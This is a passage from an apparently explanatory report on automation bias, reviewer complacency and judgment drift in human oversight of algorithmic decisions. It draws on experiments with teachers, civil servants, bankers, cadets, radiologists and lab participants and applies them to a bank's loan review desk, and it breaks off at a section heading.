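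In two experiments with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants' score. Members of the public are realistic participants because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. In a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 8.6 per cent followed the consultants' score. This difference was statistically significant and in the opposite direction to the one Link 2 predicts.

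Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, by which they mean deferring to a machine more than to a person. About one in ten participants did set aside the written evaluation in favour of a score. It is debatable whether that was a mistake, since the instructions described the score as 95 per cent accurate. The experiments are a good test of whether labelling the score as a machine's increases deference, and they found that it did not.

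They also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person concerned. In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score against the teacher when the name was Moroccan and 8.6 per cent when it was Dutch. The evidence is weak because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in a single predicted direction.

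There was no sign that the algorithm made this worse by making prejudice look neutral. When the score came from consultants, the Moroccan name raised the share who followed it from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent. When it came from the algorithm, the share rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent, although the difference between these two increases could be chance.

The civil servants, the only professionals in the study, showed no selective adherence. They followed the score less often against the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent). The much-cited finding about stereotypes therefore comes from members of the public.

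The timing may explain why, since the civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning system, with nationality as one of its inputs, to select applications for staff to check by hand. It wrongly accused many families, mostly with dual nationality, of fraud and made them repay large sums. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the staff's own investigations were discriminatory.

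In the survey, 63 per cent of the civil servants said they knew that public bodies use algorithms. More than half of these, a third of all participants, named the scandal when asked for an example. Among the 498 who had not known, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, which is no longer a reliable difference. This fits the idea that the scandal had made people wary, though any difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

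### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the test that most closely resembles real lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers saw loan applicants in pairs and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had received money in an earlier game, seen it triple, and decided how much to return. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had returned. The personnel staff made similar choices between people who had done timed arithmetic.

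About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The instructions warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning seems to have done little. They didn't follow either much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance as algorithm aversion.

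Yet even this slight influence changed which groups succeeded. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. Italian applicants also did worse under the discriminatory AI. A bank's officers could therefore often disagree with the system and still pass on its bias, because many small influences in the same direction add up.

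The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about equally with and without AI. This is some evidence against the worry that advice from a machine leads people to act more on their prejudices. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

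In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), biased advice had a far stronger influence. The 528 participants read CVs for 16 occupations and chose three of five candidates to interview. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated each candidate's race. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90 per cent of cases.

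Neither hiring experience nor previous use of AI protected people from the bias. Under some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed it, much as the Greek teachers and the clinicians acted against their own opinions.

The effect was large partly because Wilson and colleagues had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so the CVs gave no strong reason to reject the AI's choices. A loan officer who sees two equally sound applications on different days is in a similar position. Checking each file against the lending rule would not show the officer that the system recommends one kind of applicant more often in cases the rule leaves to judgement.

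### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

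Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with members of the public from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had published in 2024, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. The comparison group was the 702 participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

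These percentages appear to count every easy round with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. The cadets' rate is about half the public's either way, but the rates for wrong advice are about twice the headline figures.

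The cadets were much better at the task than the public. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups were also tested three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The study therefore can't show that West Point's training made the cadets more resistant to automation bias.

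Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to accept, because if the advice was right in about half the rounds, people must have kept their answer in nine out of ten of those. Many had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The source of the advice made no detectable difference to the cadets, who changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the human analyst. But they switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing tests. This is a sensible distinction, and a bank could encourage it by telling officers how each version of the system had performed.

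In the full sample of 9,000, by contrast, people did respond to whether the adviser was an AI. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to over-reliance than those with a lot. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study compared.

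| Study | Comparison | What participants could check | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Same mark from a colleague | List of right and wrong answers | Harsh marks corrected less |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, civil servants | Same score from consultants | Written evaluation | Score followed less |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Advice from a human analyst | Shape of the aircraft | No detectable difference |
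| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct suggestions | Mammogram | Far fewer correct ratings |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Own earlier estimate | Tissue image | Some right answers lost, estimates better on average |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Deciding alone | Applicants' details | Weak influence |
| Wilson and colleagues | Deciding alone | CVs of similar quality | Strong influence |

The studies in the first three rows compare a machine with a person, and only the teachers deferred more to the machine. The physicians followed a human expert's wrong advice as readily as a machine's. Together, these results give Link 2 little support among professionals. The large effects come from studies that compared wrong advice with correct advice or no advice. Those studies show that advice influences people, which is also true of human advice.

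This is little reassurance for a bank, because its officers did not have a human adviser on every file before the system arrived. Even if they follow the system's mistakes no more readily than a colleague's, they still make mistakes they would not have made alone.

The clarity of the evidence also matters. The school board's written evaluation plainly contradicted the score, and about nine out of ten people overrode the score. A mammogram has to be interpreted, so a suggestion can more easily influence what the reader sees. But clear evidence isn't always enough. The teachers kept part of an error that they could have found by simple counting.

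Expertise helped most when it came from experience with the task itself. Experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Among the Greek teachers, however, the AI label had a clear effect on those with a postgraduate degree, those under 51 and those who felt confident with technology, and an effect close to zero on the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the pattern is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that the officer who is best with computers will be the best reviewer.

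Finally, the machines in these tests were wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate. Their suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the radiologists' test cases and 52 per cent of the nurses' and physicians'. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer than in these tests, but rarer errors also do less damage in total. If a system is wrong in one file in 100 and officers miss 80 per cent of its errors, they let through 8 bad decisions per 1,000 files, compared with 45 per 1,000 if the system is wrong in one file in ten and they miss 45 per cent.

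### From the test to the working day

Most of these participants made between one and a few dozen decisions, which had no consequences for the people being judged. A loan officer may see the same system's recommendations for years, and might learn where the system tends to fail or might stop checking the recommendations because they are usually right. An hour-long experiment can't show which of these happens. It also leaves out the manager who asks why an officer overrides the system so often and the applicant who calls to complain.

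At the Dutch tax authority, people checked the flagged applications by hand, with access to additional information, but this did not prevent the harm. A Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women had a much better result. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. The image-reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common.

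These results come from real patients, so they are better evidence than a simulation of whether the arrangement works, but they don't contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists could follow some of the AI's mistakes and still find more cancers overall, because the AI draws their attention to others they would have missed. The trial's main outcomes were cancers found, women recalled for further tests, and cancers that appeared later. Learning how often the radiologists accepted a wrong AI rating would require reviewing the individual images.

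## Diagnosing why a reviewer stops checking

Suppose a test with planted errors shows that officers at the lending desk catch only 40 per cent of the system's mistakes. The manager still needs to find out why they miss the rest, because the remedy depends on the reason. Fewer interruptions would help officers who are distracted, but not those who confirm the score because they think it is more reliable than their own judgment.

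### Whether the officer looked

The manager can start with errors the officer missed even though a document in the file contradicted the system, and check the software log to see whether the officer opened that document. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call automation bias weak when someone follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it, and strong when someone sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. An officer who never opened the payslips shows the weak form, and one who read them and still confirmed the refusal shows the strong form.

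The terms "perceived objectivity" and "automation bias" apply only when the reviewer could reasonably have found the contradicting evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction, and they exclude cases where finding it would take an unreasonable amount of work. If an officer has 96 seconds per file and the payslips take three minutes to load, the problem is the working conditions.

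Reviewers may open a document without reading it properly. In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on what happens when people see contrary information and still act on a wrong output. People may give the information too little weight, or they may look at it without taking it in. The bank can find out which by occasionally asking officers, straight after a decision, what monthly income the payslips showed. Officers who give the right figure but confirmed the refusal anyway probably gave it too little weight, while those who can't remember it probably didn't take it in.

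The log should also record which documents officers open, because time alone can mislead. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting staff with an AI system, one group learned beforehand that the system made errors. On the first task, that group spent an average of 121 seconds on the second level of information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. Yet it spent longer on the detailed pages at that level (74 seconds against 48) and clicked more often there (22 times against 12). A manager who timed only the second level would have wrongly concluded that this group searched less carefully. Each group had only about 30 people, and their results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain.

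### Attention that goes elsewhere

An officer may fail to open the payslips because other work needs attention and the system seems to be working well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

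After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing an automated routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. The constant condition included both low and high levels of reliability, so steadiness itself seems to matter. A busy person can stop checking a system that performs consistently, even if it doesn't perform very well.

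Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. An officer who checks the file less often has less evidence for spotting a wrong recommendation, and so is more likely to accept it. The review traces both effects to excessive trust in the system. What people believe about a machine affects where they look, so attention and belief are not entirely separate causes. The review also found that bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case.

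Automation bias can occur even when reviewers have no competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found it in single tasks such as reading mammograms and heart traces. Lyell and colleagues expected more complex tasks and interruptions to change the number of automation bias errors in their prescribing experiment, but neither did. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists, time pressure didn't make reversals towards a wrong AI estimate more common, but it made them more damaging.

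If divided attention is the cause at the lending desk, misses should cluster in the hours when officers also answer the phone, and the payslips in those files should be unopened. The bank can test this by giving half the officers two hours a day when they only review files. If their catch rate doesn't improve, the manager should look for another cause before hiring more staff.

### Errors too rare to expect

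People also miss things because they rarely find any. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory task by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared 50 per cent of the time, 16 per cent when they appeared 10 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent when they appeared 1 per cent of the time.

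One explanation is that the reviewer's criterion, the level of doubt at which they object, has risen. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift of this kind. Someone who has confirmed 200 sound recommendations in a row needs a stronger reason to think that the next one is wrong. Another explanation is motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "nothing here" come to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have noticed the target. An officer with this problem might realise the mistake a second after clicking, so a button to undo the last decision would help.

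According to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, even expert mammogram readers missed cancers at 1 per cent prevalence that were found when half the cases had cancer. The low-prevalence readings took place under what seemed to be normal working conditions, where readers should have been at least as motivated as in an obvious experiment, so the misses are hard to attribute to laziness.

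Adding reviewers may help less than hoped. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed more targets when targets were rarer. Pooling several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where targets made up 10 per cent of cases. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so combining their answers mostly repeated the error.

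The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to do so, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones, and these also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted errors are therefore a good way to measure how well a desk catches mistakes, but the bank shouldn't count on them to make it catch more.

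To test whether the rarity of errors is the cause, the bank can plant errors more often for a few weeks. If officers then catch a larger share of them but also make more false overrides, they have probably lowered their threshold for overriding because they expect errors.

### What it costs to object

Many reviewers can confirm a recommendation with one click but have to fill in a form to override it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such a difference in effort with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some of them wrong. Everyone had to say whether each value was right, but only half had to supply the correct value when they said it was wrong.

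The people with this extra work objected less often, so they let more wrong values stand but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The extra work seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept values, without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

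One odd table may have helped keep accuracy up. Its value was correct, but only 21 per cent of people accepted it, so anything that discouraged objections would have raised accuracy on that table. In lending, missing an error often costs more than overriding a correct value. When it does, accepting values more readily does harm even if accuracy stays the same.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong outputs and another correct them. They leave open whether loan officers behave like their participants, but a bank can easily test this by letting half its officers flag doubtful recommendations with one click for a month while a colleague completes the paperwork. If those officers flag many more files than the other half, and a good share of the extra flags are justified, the paperwork was discouraging objections.

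Paying for accuracy may not make up for the effort. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and it had no clear effect. The bonus was small and few could win it, or people may already have been doing their best. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a more general reason why such schemes become expensive as machines improve. A decision ends up wrong only if the machine errs and the reviewer misses the error, so its probability is

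p(1 − q)

where p is the machine's error rate and q the catch rate. Say careful reading raises an officer's catch rate from 30 to 80 per cent. With a machine that errs in 10 per cent of cases, the share of right decisions rises by 5 percentage points. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, it rises by only half a point, and a bonus for each right decision must be ten times as large to reward the same care. As p approaches zero, the required bonus grows without limit. Paying for planted errors caught avoids this, though false overrides then need to count against the officer.

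### Errors that are hard to verify

Some officers look carefully and still miss the error. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected 82 per cent of values with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the definitions to see. They spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones, so the time they took didn't reveal this difficulty. At the bank, a mistyped income resembles the swapped digits, but whether a seasonal bonus counts as verified income is more like the errors that depend on definitions, and telling officers to pay attention won't help them decide.

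A more accurate system can leave errors that are harder to detect. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers checked whether two faces matched by an algorithm belonged to the same person. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting reviewers caught less than half the share of them that they had caught at looser settings, presumably because the remaining pairs looked more alike. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors after an update, the reason may be that the easy errors are gone, so a manager should check whether the kinds of error have changed before blaming the reviewers.

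The bank can give the missed files to other officers with the recommendation hidden. If those officers also get the files wrong, the recommendation isn't the main problem, and clearer rules might help, or a screen that shows the payslip figure beside the one the system used. If they get most of the files right, something about seeing the recommendation is causing their colleagues' mistakes.

### Belief in the machine

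Perceived objectivity could produce either form of automation bias. An officer who relies on the machine heuristic and assumes the score is neutral may see no point in opening the payslips. Another may open them, find that the applicant earns more than the system assumed, and conclude that sympathy is biasing their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues call this second response epistemic deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own only because of its source.

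In the log, however, an unopened payslip looks the same whether the officer trusted the score or wanted to go home. Skitka and colleagues have the most useful evidence on the difference. Jovchevski and colleagues recount an early study, in which all the relevant information was easy to see, that found people who believed computer decisions were superior were much more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In later work, published in 2000, the relationship was weak, and Skitka and colleagues argued that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. So belief in the computer may matter most where checking is already easy.

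An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, comes closer to isolating belief. Participants played a game in which they judged from another player's past choices whether that player would cooperate, and had to decide whether to cooperate themselves. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when the AI advised it. The expert's advice had no significant effect.

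These people had already made their assessment, so saving effort is a poor explanation for abandoning it. The result supports Link 2 more strongly than most tests on professionals do. But the figures come from one subgroup in a game, and they don't show whether people thought the AI was more objective or just better at predicting.

Jovchevski and colleagues also count the 38 cases in which Rosbach's pathologists gave up a correct estimate as strong automation bias. This classification is less convincing because the pathologists may not have remembered their first estimate after two weeks.

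A reviewer's attitude to AI is even weaker evidence of why they stopped checking. Beck and colleagues found that participants with a more favourable view of AI left more wrong values uncorrected and were less accurate. But these views came from a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the final participants had taken. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, and they also rejected more correct values. Reviewers can also defer to AI without having a favourable opinion of it. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study rated the machine lower but still corrected its harsh marks less.

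People may also defer to a machine to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. A bank officer with the same motive can explain what is wrong with a recommendation and will confirm it anyway. Telling officers more about the system's faults won't help while the bank blames them only for mistaken overrides.

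If the label test shows that officers check less when the label names the system than when it names a colleague, it makes sense to work on what they think of the system. But a general talk about why machines err could backfire. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

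Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction when a person makes a decision, through reflection machines, which pose questions about the person's reasoning, and defeaters, which provide a reason to doubt the output. A defeater might be an on-screen note to the officer that the system has data on few applicants with irregular income.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Some officers stop checking because they understand that reviewing can cost more than it saves. In the earlier bank example, a wrong decision costs 120 euros and a review costs 5. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 files contain 10 errors, which cost 1,200 euros. Reviewing all 1,000 files costs 5,000 euros, so even a reviewer who caught every error would lose the bank money. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* similarly describes people's reluctance to report rare targets as probably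 adaptive in most natural circumstances.

How long to check is also a matter of degree. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of still not having found an error falls steadily with time. The break-even error rate, below which checking doesn't pay, is

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

κ is the average time needed to find an error, c is the time later lost to an undetected error, and R is the time needed to repair a detected one. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, the break-even error rate, q†, is about 0.85 per cent. Above that rate, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by q†. At an error rate of 10 per cent, this is about 12 minutes, enough to catch 92 per cent of errors. At 1 per cent, it is 50 seconds, and the reviewer should expect to catch about 15 per cent.

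The calculation depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks an error-prone machine is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested overconfidence on AI reviewers, not people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate.

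The argument for not checking fails if errors are expensive enough. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong and a review that catches every error costs 5 euros per decision, the review is worth the cost if an error costs more than 500 euros. A bank that counts only its own losses may put the cost of an error below that, even though a wrongly refused applicant can lose a house.

It also fails when errors are correlated. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants have short credit histories, and the system is wrong about 8 of them but only about 2 of the other 980. The system is still right 99 per cent of the time, but the expected harm is 48 euros for each file with a short history and about 24 cents for each of the others, so the bank should review all 20. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an officer who knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers but accepts its high-risk label for an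 applicant with irregular income, because the system has generally done well. Its general record is a bad reason to defer on the kind of file where it is known to be weak.

The error rate can also change. The 99 per cent accuracy rate was measured on past files, and perhaps on an older version of the system. By Lijo's calculation, the bank would need to check 352 files and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, and it would have to start the count again after each update. If the rate rises after everyone has stopped checking, nobody will notice. The bank therefore still needs to check a random sample, even when reviewing every file isn't worthwhile.

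If reduced checking is the right policy, the bank should adopt it openly. An officer who quietly decides to skip the payslips may be wrong about the error rate, and a refusal letter that mentions an officer's review would then overstate how much a human checked (human-washing).

### Matching the remedy to the sign

Officers can stop checking for several reasons at once, so the bank should first try a remedy on half of them and compare their catch rate and false-override rate with the other half's.

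| Sign at the lending desk | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Officers leave contradictory documents unopened, mainly while doing other tasks | Divided attention | Set aside time for reviewing alone |
| Officers can't reach the documents in the time they have | Evidence out of reach | Put the documents on the same screen, or allow more time |
| Catches and false overrides both rise when planted errors become more common | Errors too rare to expect | Short practice sessions with frequent errors and feedback |
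| Officers notice the mistake just after clicking | Habitual response | Let them take back a decision |
| Justified objections rise when flagging takes one click | Cost of objecting | Let a colleague complete the correction |
| Officers miss the same errors with the recommendation hidden | Errors hard to verify | Clarify the rule and show the relevant figures side by side |
| Officers check less when the advice carries the system's name | Belief in the machine | Show where the system fails on this kind of file |
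| Officers can explain the error but confirm it anyway | Fear of blame | Change how the bank treats mistaken overrides |
| Officers check little, and a blind sample finds few, cheap and scattered errors | Reasonable economy | Review risky groups and a random sample |

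## Detecting drift from what the operator intended

A loan officer who reads every file carefully can still miss drift, partly because the officer's own idea of a good reason to refuse a loan may have changed. To detect drift, the bank has to compare many decisions with a standard that neither the officer nor the system can change.

### Four sources of drift

An AI system's recommendations can drift because the system changes or because its data does. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), AI models rated research papers on a four-point scale. Version 4.6 of Anthropic's model Claude Opus gave 18 of 22 papers a 3, while version 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers from the same sample a 2. If a bank's supplier made such a switch, the bank could start refusing many more applicants overnight. Recommendations can also shift without an update when different people start to apply.

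The system may be trained for a stand-in rather than the operator's real aim. The bank wants decisions that follow its lending rule, but the supplier may have trained the system to predict repayment. Where the two conflict, the system's decisions follow predicted repayment. A stand-in can also get worse while the system stays the same. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compared human reviews for a machine-learning conference with ratings from an AI whose model and instructions never changed. Human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary around the time chatbots made it easy to produce, but the AI kept rewarding it. The AI's scores still agreed with human scores about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another, so nobody could have found the problem in the agreement figures.

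The officer's own standard may move towards the system's. The two may also move together if the supplier retrains the system on decisions officers made after seeing its advice.

An officer with a steady standard has some chance of noticing a changed system or a poor stand-in because the recommendations begin to look wrong, but this protection fails once the officer's standard also shifts.

### How people learn a machine's bias

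In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built such a loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified new sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

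The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When trained on labels that were correct apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when the labels were random with the same tilt, it classified every set as sad because "sad" was always the more likely answer. A bank's past decisions are noisy in this sense wherever the lending rule leaves room for judgement, so a system retrained on those decisions might turn officers' slight bias into a strong one.

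In the last step, 50 new people judged 300 sets each. They answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers can show drift because they gave them before seeing the network's. Before people had any contact with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, 56.3 per cent of their first answers were "more sad", and in the last of six blocks 61.4 per cent were. People's own judgement had shifted, so they were not only giving in to the network on particular sets.

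Glickman and Sharot ran three more groups of 50 people to find out whether the network's answers or the AI label caused this. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant. The second saw participants' answers labeled correctly, and the third saw participants' answers labeled as an AI's.

| Whose answers people saw | Label | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer when contradicted |
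|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| The network's | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People's | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People's | Person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

The AI label doubled or nearly tripled how often people gave in. It affected their first answers less, by about 2 points on average, and this effect was statistically detectable only in how the bias grew from block to block. Like Klingbeil and colleagues' cooperation game, this supports Link 2, because people deferred more to the same kind of answers when they thought a machine had given them. But the faces disappeared after half a second, so nobody could go back and check.

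People may also fail to notice the influence. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, working in turn with three programs. One was always correct, one was on average 25 points too high, and one made random errors. People again answered before seeing the program's estimate. Their estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high with the biased program. In a longer run, 50 people worked only with the biased program, and their bias reached 5 points. The correct program made people more accurate, so the same kind of learning can also help.

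Participants thought the correct program had influenced them much more than the biased one, although by Glickman and Sharot's measure the two had influenced them equally. They thought the biased program had influenced them about as much as the random one. The bank would therefore learn little by asking officers whether the system has changed their judgement.

People can pick up a bias even when the machine gives no advice. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, people chose the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. There was no such rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

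### Bias that outlasts the machine

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after its advice is removed. Participants sorted invented tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI's advice was right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. In an experiment with 199 people, the AI group got 35 per cent of these samples wrong, compared with 6 per cent for the group without it. After the advice was removed, the AI group still got 18 per cent wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the other group. The AI group also tended to sort new, evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's bias.

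In a second experiment, with 197 people, the error rate was 37 per cent with the AI on and 33 per cent after it was turned off, a drop that could be due to chance. Working alone first did not protect people, since those who had got only 7 per cent of these samples wrong by themselves got 37 per cent wrong when the AI began to advise them. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

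The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so these experiments show only that the bias lasts for minutes. Vicente and Matute also acknowledge that some people may simply have needed time to start looking carefully again.

*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids, describes a longer change in a nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard, who oversaw a model that judged kidney ultrasounds. The model was in a silent trial, so its output was not used in care, but Rickard learned to predict that output. Over three years, the share of children with one kidney condition whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The hospital considers this an improvement, but with one clinician and no comparison group, it is hard to say how much the model contributed. Still, a bank that runs a new system silently beside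 its officers should keep the output off their screens, because seeing it may change the decisions the trial needs for comparison.

### Whether a warning helps

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), the same two psychologists, Vicente and Matute, tested a simple remedy. They repeated the tissue task, varying what participants learned about the AI beforehand. The table shows participants' errors on the samples for which the AI was always wrong.

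| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
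| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20 per cent of the AI's advice was wrong made fewer errors when using it than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The equivalent statement that 80 per cent was correct had no reliable effect. In the second experiment, a general warning roughly halved errors, both while people used the AI and afterwards.

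In the third experiment, people with the warning made almost as many errors while the AI was on as people without it. Once the AI was off, people without the warning still did worse than those who had never had the AI, while people with the warning did not differ reliably from that group. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced inherited bias, but the difference between people with and without the warning, 15 against 24 per cent, was not statistically significant.

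After the AI was turned off, people who had been warned made fewer errors in all three experiments, so a warning probably helps somewhat. In the first two experiments, however, the warning made no detectable difference to how people sorted the evenly mixed samples. Warnings also had little effect in the chatbot study by Ibrahim and colleagues. A bank can show officers the system's error rate at almost no cost, but it can't rely on this to keep their standards from shifting.

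### Why agreement stays high while both move

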